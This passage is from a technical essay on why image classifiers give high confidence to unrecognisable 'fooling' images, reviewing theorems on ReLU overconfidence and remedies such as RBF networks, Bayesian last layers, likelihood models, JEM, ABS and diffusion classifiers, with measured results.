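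ProoD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, practically the same as with ordinary training. On a set of nine kinds of animal from ImageNet, it was 97.25%, against 96.34% with ordinary training. But ProoD's guarantees for noise were weaker than GOOD's. On smoothed noise, its guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 38.2%, against 72.9% for a retrained GOOD network. For CIFAR-100, ProoD's was 9.0%. Meinke and colleagues also showed that no method at the time, including theirs, could give a useful guarantee for a fixed cut-off, such as one that lets 95% of familiar photographs through.

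Their searches came within 1.4 percentage points of the guaranteed figures, so a tighter calculation would hardly improve those figures, and any substantial improvement has to come from training a better network. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) similarly concluded that certified defences in general could not yet compete with worst-case training when each pixel value could change by 8 steps out of 255. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) removed one restriction with a guarantee that works for any network without further training and covers all images within a certain Euclidean distance.

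### What the ceilings cover

Each of these guarantees covers only a small neighbourhood around one chosen image. For CIFAR-10, the neighbourhood contains images whose 3,072 pixel values each differ from the chosen image's by at most 0.01. Covering every possible image of that size would take about 10⁵²¹⁹ such neighbourhoods. A network can have a low confidence ceiling around every noise image in a test and still be confident in nearly all images outside those neighbourhoods.

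A black canvas could have its own guarantee, but at this size it would cover only pictures in which no value exceeds 0.01, and the bright dots that SPOOF adds are far above that. Larger neighbourhoods help only up to a point. A neighbourhood that extends 0.5 in each direction from an even grey contains every possible image, including the photographs of cats and dogs that the classifier has to recognise with high confidence, so no useful classifier can have a low ceiling on its confidence there. A guarantee against all fooling images would have to cover every image except the recognisable ones, and a region defined by a fixed distance from a chosen image can't do that.

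## What can be proved about confidence far from the training data

The confidence ceilings that GOOD calculates hold only near chosen images, but other theorems cover every distance from the training images. The best known, by Hein and colleagues, shows that in the most common type of network, moving far enough in almost any direction pushes the confidence in some class toward 100%, however large the training set was.

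### Why one class always wins

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. ResNet-50 uses ReLUs, but ViT-B/16 uses smoother units.

For any given image, each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus an offset, as in the four-pixel classifier. The on-off patterns therefore divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own weights and offset. Each region is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

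Multiplying all the pixel values of an image by a larger and larger factor moves it along a straight ray away from black. The proof follows that ray:

1. The ray can't leave a region and come back, because convexity would put everything in between in the same region. With finitely many regions, it must enter a last one and stay there.
2. In the last region every logit changes at a constant rate along the ray, and one class has the highest rate.
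3. That class's lead over each of the others grows without limit, so softmax pushes its confidence towards 100%.

The theorem's only condition is that no two classes have exactly the same weights within a region. Hein and colleagues call this very mild and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it. The theorem holds for "almost any" direction, meaning all except those along which the two leading classes tie exactly.

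Suppose a classifier has two logits that are equal at the start of the last region, and one then grows relative to the other by 0.1 per unit of distance. After a distance r, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1r)), which is 73% at 10 units, 88% at 20 and 99% at about 46. If the largest logit instead grows at this rate relative to each of 999 others, again from a level start, confidence reaches 99% at about 115 units.

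The conditions don't involve the number of training images or classes. Both can affect the weights, and so the distance at which confidence gets high, but they can't change the limit. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only increases that distance.

Hein and colleagues measured the factor by which noise had to be multiplied before a network classified it with 99.9% confidence. For ordinary networks, the median factor was 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 9.9 on CIFAR-100, so having ten times as many classes, with the same number of training images, raised it by only about a fifth. ACET, which trains networks on worst-case noise, raised the factor to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

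In a small experiment, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained ReLU networks with twelve hidden units to reproduce the curve x² from between 5 and 150 points. The output of such a network is made of straight pieces, and each unit can add at most one bend. With more points, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra points mainly helped the network put its bends in better places. Beyond the last bend, the output is a straight line however many points are used.

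The theorem doesn't cover GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that many transformers use. Rocha and colleagues measured a GELU network and found that its error grew without levelling off on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows almost linearly on one side and fades to zero on the other. This one measurement isn't a proof, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to ReLU.

### Images have edges

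Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the image furthest from black is pure white, at a distance equal to the square root of the number of pixel values. This distance is 28 for an MNIST digit, 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 388 for a colour photograph 224 pixels wide. If one logit gains 0.1 for each unit of distance from black, confidence reaches at most 94% on a digit-sized image but can pass 99% on the larger ones.

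Even this calculation assumes that the ray is already in its last region. Within the pixel range, the ray may cross several regions, and a different class may lead in each. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee high confidence on any image with valid pixel values. The evidence that such images can get high confidence comes from experiments. In one, multiplied noise still fooled ordinary networks after Hein and colleagues clipped it to the valid range.

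### Networks that lose confidence with distance

Hein and colleagues proved the opposite result for radial-basis-function (RBF) networks. Such a network compares an image x with stored training images x₁, x₂ and so on, and its logit for class k is

sum over stored images l of αₖₗ × exp(−γ × squared distance between x and xₗ)

Each term shrinks to zero as x moves away from the stored image. Far from all of them, every logit is close to zero and softmax gives each of the K classes about 1/K. More exactly, every confidence is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training image satisfies

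r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(α / ln(1 + Kε))

α is the sum of the absolute differences between two classes' weights over all the stored images, for the pair of classes that makes this sum largest. With K = 10, ε = 0.01, α = 100 and γ = 1, ln(1.1) is about 0.0953, 100 divided by this is about 1,049, and the logarithm of that is 6.96. The square root of 6.96 is 2.64, and every image further than this from all the training images gets between 9% and 11% confidence for each class. If α were ten times larger, the distance would be only 3.04. The result applies to real images because it holds at finite distances.

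However, with γ = 1 the network would be almost useless on photographs. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.05 moves it a distance of 2.77, which is enough for the network to lose nearly all confidence if no other training image is closer. A smaller γ lets the network recognise images farther from the training data, but it also increases the distance at which the guarantee of low confidence begins. At γ = 0.01 that distance is 26.4, about half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one.

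Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same trade-off in 2014. Their small RBF network mislabelled 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. They found that RBF units handle changes such as a shift of the picture poorly, and that deep networks with enough of this damping were hard to train. Hein and colleagues say that finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee is a very important open problem.

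### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues' own explanation of fooling doesn't depend on infinite distances. In a linear classifier, shifting every pixel by ε in whichever direction its weight favours changes the logit by

ε × m × n

where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixel values. The shift in each pixel stays the same as pictures get larger, but the effects add up. With m = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the logit changes by 0.4 for a digit, 1.5 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 75 for a photograph 224 pixels wide. An adversarial example has to keep ε small, while a fooling image that starts from mid-grey can use an ε of 0.5, which makes each of these changes ten times larger.

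The change grows more slowly if classifiers for larger pictures have smaller weights. If the sum of the squared weights stayed the same, for example, the change would grow only with the square root of n.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are close to linear because designers choose nearly linear units, which are easy to train. When they moved a digit image along a single direction, the logits changed in long straight stretches and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. Nguyen and colleagues cited this work to support their view that classes occupy far more space than their training images do.

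If linearity is the cause, fooling images should be easy to find. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with noise images, drawing every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever any class got more than 50% confidence. Each unit in a maxout network, the main type they tested, outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so the network is also piecewise linear.

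| Classifier | Training data | Errors on noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear classifier with softmax | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The linear classifier's result shows that fooling doesn't require a deep network, and the RBF network's zero error rate fits the theorem. The noise did not make the networks predict every class, though. The MNIST maxout network labelled 45.3% of its errors "5" and none "8", and the CIFAR-10 network labelled about half of its errors "frog". Making a network predict a chosen class took at least one step along the gradient.

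This noise is also further from the data than any image can be, because about two thirds of its normally distributed values lie outside MNIST's range of 0 to 1. When Hein and colleagues gave a digit network smoothed noise within that range, its average confidence was only 46.3%. The networks and the noise both differed, but a linear explanation predicts such a gap between inputs of different sizes. The noise table is therefore better evidence about behaviour far from the data than about images.

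Goodfellow and colleagues also tried two remedies. A maxout network trained on noise stopped making errors on it and lost no accuracy on digits, but a single gradient step away from the noise fooled it again. Penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values addresses the mechanism more directly, because shifting every pixel by ε can change a linear classifier's output by at most ε times that sum. But even a small penalty on the first layer left the network with more than 5% error on its training images.

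### When confidence fades instead

An experiment with less extreme inputs seems to contradict the ReLU theorem. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) compared predictions on eight datasets, mostly of images, with predictions on versions shifted away from the training data, such as photographs with added noise or sketches of the objects in ImageNet. The less the test inputs resembled the training data, the closer the predictions came to the average distribution of training labels. With ten equally common classes, that distribution is 10% for each class.

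The proposed explanation is that the later layers respond strongly only to a few directions that training images use. Unfamiliar images mostly miss those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed offsets determine the output, which is then roughly the average label distribution.

The two results are compatible because Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues prove their result for inputs of limited size. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. On adversarial digits the signal was stronger than on genuine digits, and the predictions were further from the average, probably because the search had found the few directions to which the layers respond. A network that estimated people's ages also gave higher ages when random specks covered the faces, perhaps because it treated uneven texture as wrinkles. Neither exception involves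 fooling images, but both show that unfamiliar input doesn't always weaken the signal. A search for fooling images keeps the changes that strengthen it.

### Uncertain weights

Since scaling the input makes the logits grow, one remedy is to make the network's uncertainty grow with them. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, and it averages its predictions over that distribution. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that, for two classes, treating only the last layer this way is enough to limit confidence far from the training data.

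Suppose that the last layer receives a single feature φ and multiplies it by a weight with mean μ and variance v. The confidence is then approximately 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where

z = μφ / √(1 + (π/8) v φ²)

When φ is large, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to φ, so z levels off at μ / √(πv/8). The table shows this for μ = 2.

| Feature φ | Fixed weight | Variance 1 | Variance 4 |
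|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 84.5% | 77.7% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 95.9% | 83.1% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 96.0% | 83.1% |

The theorem gives the same kind of limit on confidence for a full last layer. The method doesn't change which of the two classes the network picks, and a limit of 96% would still allow very confident mistakes. Raising the variance lowers the limit but also lowers confidence in genuine images.

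More training data may weaken this protection. Kristiadi and colleagues calculate the variance from how sharply the total loss over the training images rises when the weights change. Each added image generally makes that rise sharper, which reduces the variance. With a variance of 0.25, the limit in the example would be 99.8%.

They also tested networks with more than two classes, which the theorem doesn't cover, on noise multiplied by 2,000. The all-layer figures are for the more accurate of their two approximations.

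| Trained on | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer | Bayesian in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| House numbers | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

The last-layer method worked well on three datasets and failed completely on MNIST. It also lowered average confidence on CIFAR-10 test images from 97.1% to 92.8%. The experiments didn't test fooling images directly, because noise multiplied by 2,000 isn't an image and the researchers didn't search for images that fool the classifier.

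*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) removes the remaining overconfidence in theory. Without the extension, the variance of the logit grows with the square of the distance from the training data, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as the logit itself. The extension adds a random component whose variance is negligible near the training data and grows with the cube of the distance. Far away, the uncertainty then outgrows the logit, and confidence falls to 1/K for any number of classes K. The proof relies on approximating the network as linear in its weights.

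### Other limits far from the data

Layer normalisation, which many transformers use, rescales a layer's outputs to the same average and spread for every input. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one such layer keeps the average output of an infinitely wide network within a fixed limit for every input. Without such a layer, there is always some training set that leads to unlimited outputs. The theorem assumes training with a squared-error loss rather than softmax. The number of training examples is a factor in the formula for the limit, so a larger dataset loosens the guarantee unless other terms compensate.

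Bounding the logits also does not necessarily prevent fooling, because a network can stay within loose bounds and still have a large enough gap between its top logit and the others to reach 99% confidence. ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation throughout, and SPOOF still fooled it.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained a stronger guarantee by adding two simple models of how probable an image is. One describes the familiar training images and the other a broad collection of unfamiliar ones. Each is a sum of bell curves, and the curves for unfamiliar images are wider. If familiar and unfamiliar images are equally common, the confidence in class y is

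(p_in × classifier's confidence in y + p_out / K) / (p_in + p_out)

where p_in and p_out are the probabilities of the image under the two models. Take one-dimensional "images", with a familiar curve of width 1, an unfamiliar curve of width 2, both centred at 0, and ten classes. Even if the classifier itself is always 100% sure, the final confidence is 70% at the centre, 38% at a distance of 2 and 10.4% at a distance of 4.

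Meinke and Hein's theorem calculates the distance from the training images beyond which confidence must be close to 1/K. This limit applies to every image beyond that distance, including valid ones, rather than only to images around one noise image. They measure distance relative to how much training images vary in each direction, so noise counts as far away if it varies in directions where photographs hardly do. They also certified areas around noise images where their classifier's confidence cannot exceed 1.1 times 1/K. Searches of the same areas found high-confidence images for every competing method on at least one dataset.

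The guarantee still depends on the distance measure. An unrecognisable image can get high confidence if it is close to the training images by this measure, and a real photograph gets low confidence if it is far from them.

Another approach models the probability of the network's internal features instead of the pixels. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting the responses of single cells, uses a theorem of this kind. Far enough along the ray, a ReLU network's features change linearly, as its logits do. Under mild conditions, the probability of those features therefore falls to zero as the input grows, so the growth that makes softmax overconfident can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. But the guarantee holds only in the limit. Noise can have the same features as a genuine class, like the images that got past OpenMax, and those features would not look improbable.

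### Four meanings of "structural"

Calling fooling "structural" means that it comes from how classifiers are built and trained, so scale alone won't remove it. At least four properties fit that description, and they need different remedies.

The softmax forces a choice among known classes. An extra class, a reject option or a separate output for each class addresses this, but adding more ordinary classes leaves the forced choice in place. In the noise experiment, replacing softmax with separate outputs cut the errors from 98.35% to 68%, so the forced choice explains part of the problem but not most of it. Generative classifiers that use Bayes' rule have the same limitation as discriminative ones, since they also divide a total probability of 100% among their classes.

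Piecewise linearity comes from the network's design, so it too can occur with any kind of training, including training without labels. RBF units, uncertain weights and models of image probability all limit its effect far from the data. More images and more classes don't, because they leave the network piecewise linear. Its importance for actual images is less clear, because ViT-B/16 isn't piecewise linear and the searches fooled it about as easily as any other network.

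The loss also has no terms for inputs unlike the training data. Training on unfamiliar photographs, or on the most confidently classified input near a noise image, adds such terms, but it protects reliably only near the inputs used. Adding photographs of the known classes doesn't add these terms, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments it made the high-confidence regions larger. This property is the closest to what Nguyen and colleagues blamed on discriminative training, but it isn't limited to discriminative training, because DINOv3 learned without labels and its training doesn't cover such images either. A generative model differs in principle because its probabilities must add up to one over all possible images, so raising the probability of the training images lowers it elsewhere.

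Finally, there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, and a classifier that was confident about only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them would still be confident about 10⁶³⁹⁸. No dataset could include more than a negligible fraction of these. Using smaller or coarser images reduces the number of possible inputs but loses detail. Restricting Fort's search to the original small pictures did make it less effective. The size of the input space is a problem for every image classifier, generative or not, but it doesn't cause fooling by itself. The RBF network with γ = 1 has just as many possible inputs, and it gives almost all of them about 10% for each class.

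## Whether classifiers that also model the images are harder to fool

Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that classifiers would be harder to fool if they also modeled p(x), the probability of the image itself, but they had to leave the idea untested. Researchers can now test it because generative models can handle images as large as ImageNet's. However, many of these models give higher probabilities to unfamiliar or blank images than to photographs like those they trained on. Some generative classifiers do better than ordinary ones against searches that start from noise, but those searches were weaker than the ones that fooled AlexNet and its successors.

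### The argument from 2014

The argument is that discriminative models give each class far more space than its photographs fill, and that a generative model would assign a low p(x) to fooling images in the excess space, so a system could discount its confidence in them. The 2014 paper says only that generative models "may be more difficult to fool".

Salvatore and colleagues' measurements of high-confidence regions give good support to the claim about space, but DINOv3's failure shows that label prediction isn't the only cause of fooling. The rest of the argument depends on whether fooling images get a low p(x).

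### House numbers that outscore photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with existing images. Their main model was Glow, which converts an image step by step into numbers that follow a normal distribution and can calculate the image's probability density exactly. The density is usually reported in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more probable image.

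A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per pixel value on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 on pictures of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Fewer bits mean a higher probability. Over 3,072 pixel values the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number was about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as probable under the model as a typical photograph. A Glow model trained on small pictures of clothing likewise averaged 2.958 bits per pixel value on clothing and 1.833 on handwritten digits.

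Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem in two kinds of generative model besides Glow, and averaging five Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. In the reverse case, however, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

Constant images, in which every pixel has the same value, were the most probable of all, scoring 0.589 bits on the CIFAR-10 model. SPOOF's fooling images are similar, since they are plain canvases with a few dots. A constant image's total score is about 8,800 bits lower than an ordinary photograph's, and lower scores mean higher probability. If each recoloured value added 20 bits, an image could contain more than 400 of them and still be more probable than the photograph. SPOOF changes about 1% to 4% of the pixels, or 10 to 40 pixels at this size. Nalisnick and colleagues did not test such images, so this is only a rough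 estimate, but it suggests that an alarm for low p(x) would miss them.

### Why density misleads

Part of the explanation is contrast. For a simplified version of Glow, and assuming that both sets of images have the same average, Nalisnick and colleagues estimate how much higher the average log-likelihood of house numbers is than that of CIFAR-10 photographs:

(12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²) / (2s²)

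The three a's come from the model's weights for each colour, and s² is the variance of the normal distribution that Glow maps images to. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are how much more the photographs vary than the house numbers in each colour. Since squares can't be negative, the model gives house numbers a higher likelihood whatever weights it learns. Reducing the contrast of any picture should also raise its likelihood, and it did when the researchers turned CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers greyer.

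By contrast, the same formula predicts that static should get a lower likelihood than the photographs. Static with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely has a summed variance of about 85 per colour at this size, compared with 59 to 68 for the photographs. The 2014 expectation may therefore be right for static but wrong for smooth or nearly blank images. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) similarly describes the failures as affecting unfamiliar data that is "simpler" than the training set.

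A more general reason is that the point of highest density in a many-dimensional distribution can be very unlike its samples. Suppose a model treats 3,072 pixel values as independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The image with the highest density is all zeros, a flat grey. But thousands of small deviations add up, so almost every image drawn from the model is at a distance of about 55 from that grey. The grey image is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as dense as a typical sample, yet sampling would practically never produce it.

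Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore propose checking whether an image's likelihood is close to the usual value rather than whether it is high. Their test caught unfamiliar images in several cases where likelihood alone had failed, and it would reject the flat grey image. A deliberate search could still find images that pass the test. In the example, an image with one value at 55.4 and zeros elsewhere has the same density as a typical sample. Real pixel values are limited, but a search could spread the same total over many pixels.

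### A classifier that draws digits

Schott and colleagues built a generative classifier for MNIST in the same 2018 paper in which they fooled a network with worst-case training. Their model, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), has a separate drawing network for each digit, which turns a short list of numbers z into a picture G(z). To classify an image x, ABS looks for the list that makes each network's picture as similar to x as possible. Leaving out constants, the score for a digit is

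−(squared distance between G(z) and x) / (2σ²) − (penalty for an unusual z)

For each of the ten digits, ABS tries 8,000 random lists and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. It therefore makes 80,000 trial drawings per image before the refinement starts.

Dividing these scores by their total, as Bayes' rule does, would still give high confidence to an image that no network can draw, as long as one of them does slightly less badly than the others. Schott and colleagues prevent this by adding a small constant η for each digit:

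(exp(α × score of the digit) + η) / (sum over all digits of (exp(α × score) + η))

α only sets the scale. Suppose the exponential is 1 for the right digit and practically zero for the others, and η is 0.0125. The confidence is then 90%, the median that Schott and colleagues aimed for on genuine digits. For a meaningless image, the largest exponential might be 0.001 and the others 0.000001. Adding η then lowers the confidence from 99.1% to 10.7%, hardly more than the 10% of an even split across the ten digits.

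The researchers then started from random noise and followed the gradient to find images that each model would label "1" with at least 90% confidence. They found unrecognisable ones for an ordinary network and the network with worst-case training, but none for ABS. Adding η to ordinary networks did not help against unrecognisable images, so the digit models must matter too. The formula suggests they matter because an image can get a high ABS score only if it is close to something one of the drawing networks can produce from a fairly usual list. Fooling images would then exist only if a network could draw things that aren't digits.

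ABS was also 99.0% accurate, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary network. But its step-by-step inference means that gradients can't be calculated exactly, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may give it an unfair advantage. For adversarial examples, they compensated by using many other attacks, including some that need no gradient. The search from noise used only gradients, so its failure is weaker evidence that ABS is hard to fool.

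The design did not carry over to photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, accuracy was only 54%.

### Reading p(x) from the logits

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, found a way to get p(x) from a standard network. They treat exp(logit) as proportional to p(x, y), the probability of the image and the label together. Adding up the exponentials over all classes then gives a number proportional to p(x):

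p(x) = (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …) / Z

Nobody can calculate Z in practice, but it is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect comparisons between images. In the toy example with cat, dog and ship, the exponentials of the three logits add up to 82, so p(x) is 82/Z. If another picture's logits were all higher by 10, softmax would still give "dog" 97.3%, but p(x) would be about 22,000 times as large. This shift doesn't affect ordinary training, but Grathwohl and colleagues use it to represent the probability of the image.

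JEM (joint energy-based model) learns the labels with the usual loss. Each training step also generates an image by starting from noise, or more often from an image saved from an earlier step, and taking 20 slightly noisy gradient steps towards higher p(x). Training lowers p(x) for the generated image and raises it for real photographs. This resembles the extra-class experiments of 2014, except that the search for images runs at every training step.

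JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, against 95.8% for an ordinary network of the same type. Most of the difference came from leaving out batch normalisation, a common training aid. Removing it alone lowered the ordinary network's accuracy to 93.6%.

The next table gives AUROCs for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from four kinds of unfamiliar image, using either p(x) or the top softmax confidence.

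| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Blends of CIFAR-10 photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, p(x) | 5% | 55% | 51% | 57% |
| JEM, p(x) | 67% | 67% | 65% | 75% |
| JEM, confidence | 89% | 87% | 75% | 79% |
| Ordinary network, confidence | 93% | 85% | 77% | 62% |

JEM's p(x) does not fail on house numbers as badly as Glow's does. But it is worse at detecting unfamiliar images than JEM's confidence on all four sets, and worse than an ordinary network's confidence on three. This weakens the case for using p(x) to correct the confidence, at least for unfamiliar images that nobody found by deliberate search.

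Grathwohl and colleagues also searched, starting from noise, for images that each network would label "car" with more than 90% confidence. The search produced static for the ordinary network and images with some structure that still looked unrealistic for a network with worst-case training. For JEM, it produced images with features of cars. They conclude that JEM "does not confidently classify nonsensical images", but the published comparison covers one class and gives no success rate.

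Augustin and colleagues tested a released version of JEM and could not confirm that claim. Their search could move unfamiliar images by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. Averaged over several collections, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from these images was:

| Network | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| JEM | 75.0% | 14.6% |
| RATIO, smaller changes to photographs | 95.0% | 84.3% |

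JEM was slightly harder to fool than an ordinary network and much easier to fool than RATIO, which is trained on the worst inputs near unfamiliar photographs. Even before the search, JEM's average confidence on unfamiliar images was 69.7%, higher than the ordinary network's 62.0%. However, Augustin and colleagues separated the images by confidence alone and did not test the 2014 proposal by checking whether JEM's p(x) would have flagged the altered ones.

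JEM is also difficult to train. Each of the 20 search steps takes about as much computation as a normal training step, and the CIFAR-10 network took about 36 hours to train on one graphics processor. Training regularly broke down, so the researchers had to restart it with different settings.

### Classifying by removing noise

Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, made generative classifiers practical for photographs of ImageNet's size. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy picture, usually with a label or caption as a hint. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, use it to classify a picture as follows:

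1. Add a known pattern of random noise to the picture.
2. Run the model on the noisy picture with the hint "cat", and measure how far its prediction is from the noise that was really there.
3. Do the same with every other label, using the same noise.
4. Repeat with other patterns and strengths of noise, and average the errors for each label.

The label with the lowest average error wins, because the right hint makes the noise easier to predict. In theory, the negative of this error approximates the logarithm of p(x|y), up to a constant. Bayes' rule with equally common classes then gives the confidence:

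exp(−error for the label) / (sum over all labels of exp(−error))

If the errors are 100 for "cat" and 104 for "dog", the confidence in "cat" is 98.2%. If they are 900 and 904, it is still 98.2%, although the model now predicts the noise far worse with either label. Large errors indicate a low p(x), but the formula uses only the difference between them. Because only the differences matter, Li and colleagues can save computation by reusing the same noise for each label, which makes the differences much more precise than the errors themselves. But ignoring the size of the errors also means that their classifier doesn't flag strange images without a separate check.

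A diffusion model trained only on ImageNet was about as accurate as ordinary networks, classifying 79.1% of the photographs correctly, compared with 76.7% for ResNet-50 and 81.2% for ViT-B/16. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs chosen with the help of a ResNet-50, it reached 30.2%, against at most 20.8% for the ordinary networks. It had no such advantage on two other sets of changed photographs. Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, reached 61.4% on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels, between a small CLIP network (58.2%) and a large OpenCLIP one (76.8%).

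The main obstacle to a thorough fooling test is computing time. Stable Diffusion took about 1,000 seconds on a graphics processor to classify one ImageNet picture, even after a first round had eliminated unlikely labels. At that speed, a SPOOF search of 50,000 queries would take about 19 months for one class and nearly 1,600 years for all 1,000. The same search on AlexNet takes 12 minutes.

### Attacks on diffusion classifiers

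Classifying small images takes little enough computation to make serious attacks feasible. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, attacked several classifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 photographs. One attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, another could move the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, and a third shifted pixels slightly out of place. The table gives the accuracy after each attack.

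| Classifier | No attack | 8 steps per value | Distance 0.5 | Shifted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training with generated images | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| SBGC (generative) | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| HybViT (generative) | 95.90% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.05% |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
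| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

Two of the generative classifiers had no resistance to attack, so learning a model of the images is not enough. The diffusion classifiers did much better without being trained on any attack. The plain diffusion classifier kept exactly the same accuracy when pixels shifted. It may be immune to such shifts, or this attack, which was designed for other networks, may not work on it.

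Before classifying an image, the Robust Diffusion Classifier changes each pixel value by up to 8 levels to raise p(x), which tends to undo an attack on a photograph. A noise image would still be noise after such a small change, and the classifier would still have to choose a label for it.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how a perfect diffusion model would classify. Each class's logit would be the negative of a weighted squared distance between the picture and the real examples of that class, with nearby examples weighted most heavily. This ideal classifier resisted every attack in their test, but the perfect model is defined using the test photographs, which makes the 100% score less impressive.

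The ideal formula also shows why resisting small changes doesn't prevent fooling. Suppose images are single numbers, the weight is 1, and there are two classes with one example each, at 0 and 1. An input of 0.6 has squared distances of 0.36 and 0.16 from the examples, which gives the nearer class 55% confidence. An input of 10 has squared distances of 100 and 81, which gives the nearer class practically 100% confidence, although the input is far from both examples. A classifier that only compares the classes with each other can therefore be overconfident about strange inputs, even if it models each class perfectly.

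One attack comes close to the test the 2014 argument needs. Chen and colleagues searched for altered photographs that the classifier would mislabel and that also had a high p(x), since such images might pass through the cleaning step unchanged. The classifier's accuracy under this attack was 77.54%, so the attack was no more effective than their standard one. But the search could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps, while a search for fooling images can set it to any value.

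Later work has also concentrated on small changes. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) trained a diffusion classifier further and reports accuracies of 82.81% and 86.05% on CIFAR-10 under two kinds of attack, each with a limit of 0.05. The second kind limits Euclidean distance, and Chen and colleagues used a limit ten times as large, so the two results aren't comparable. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) instead builds a classifier on a diffusion model's internal features and reports good resistance without worst-case training. Neither result shows what happens when a search starts from a blank canvas.

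### What a strong search would look like

The claim that ordinary classifiers give their classes far too much space has held up. The simple claim that fooling images have a low p(x) has failed, because blank and low-contrast images can have a higher p(x) than photographs, though it could still be true of static. The best evidence that a generative classifier is harder to fool comes from ABS on handwritten digits, which succeeded by checking an image against each class separately and withholding confidence when none fitted.

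None of these classifiers was tested with a search comparable to those Gupta and colleagues ran on ordinary networks, which used 50,000 queries per class and several kinds of image. The searches on ABS and JEM started from noise and used gradients, and the published examples show one class for each model. The attacks on diffusion classifiers were stronger, but the images they produced stayed close to photographs.

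Testing could start with JEM, which would need the least computation because one run of the network gives both the confidence and p(x). A search starting from noise, all-black images and all-white images could look for images with at least 99% confidence whose p(x) lies in the usual range for training photographs. This would test the remedy as Nguyen and colleagues described it, and each query would take about as much computation as a query to an ordinary classifier. For a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, the average denoising error could replace p(x), and a gradient search would avoid most of the computation needed for SPOOF's one-value-at-a-time method.
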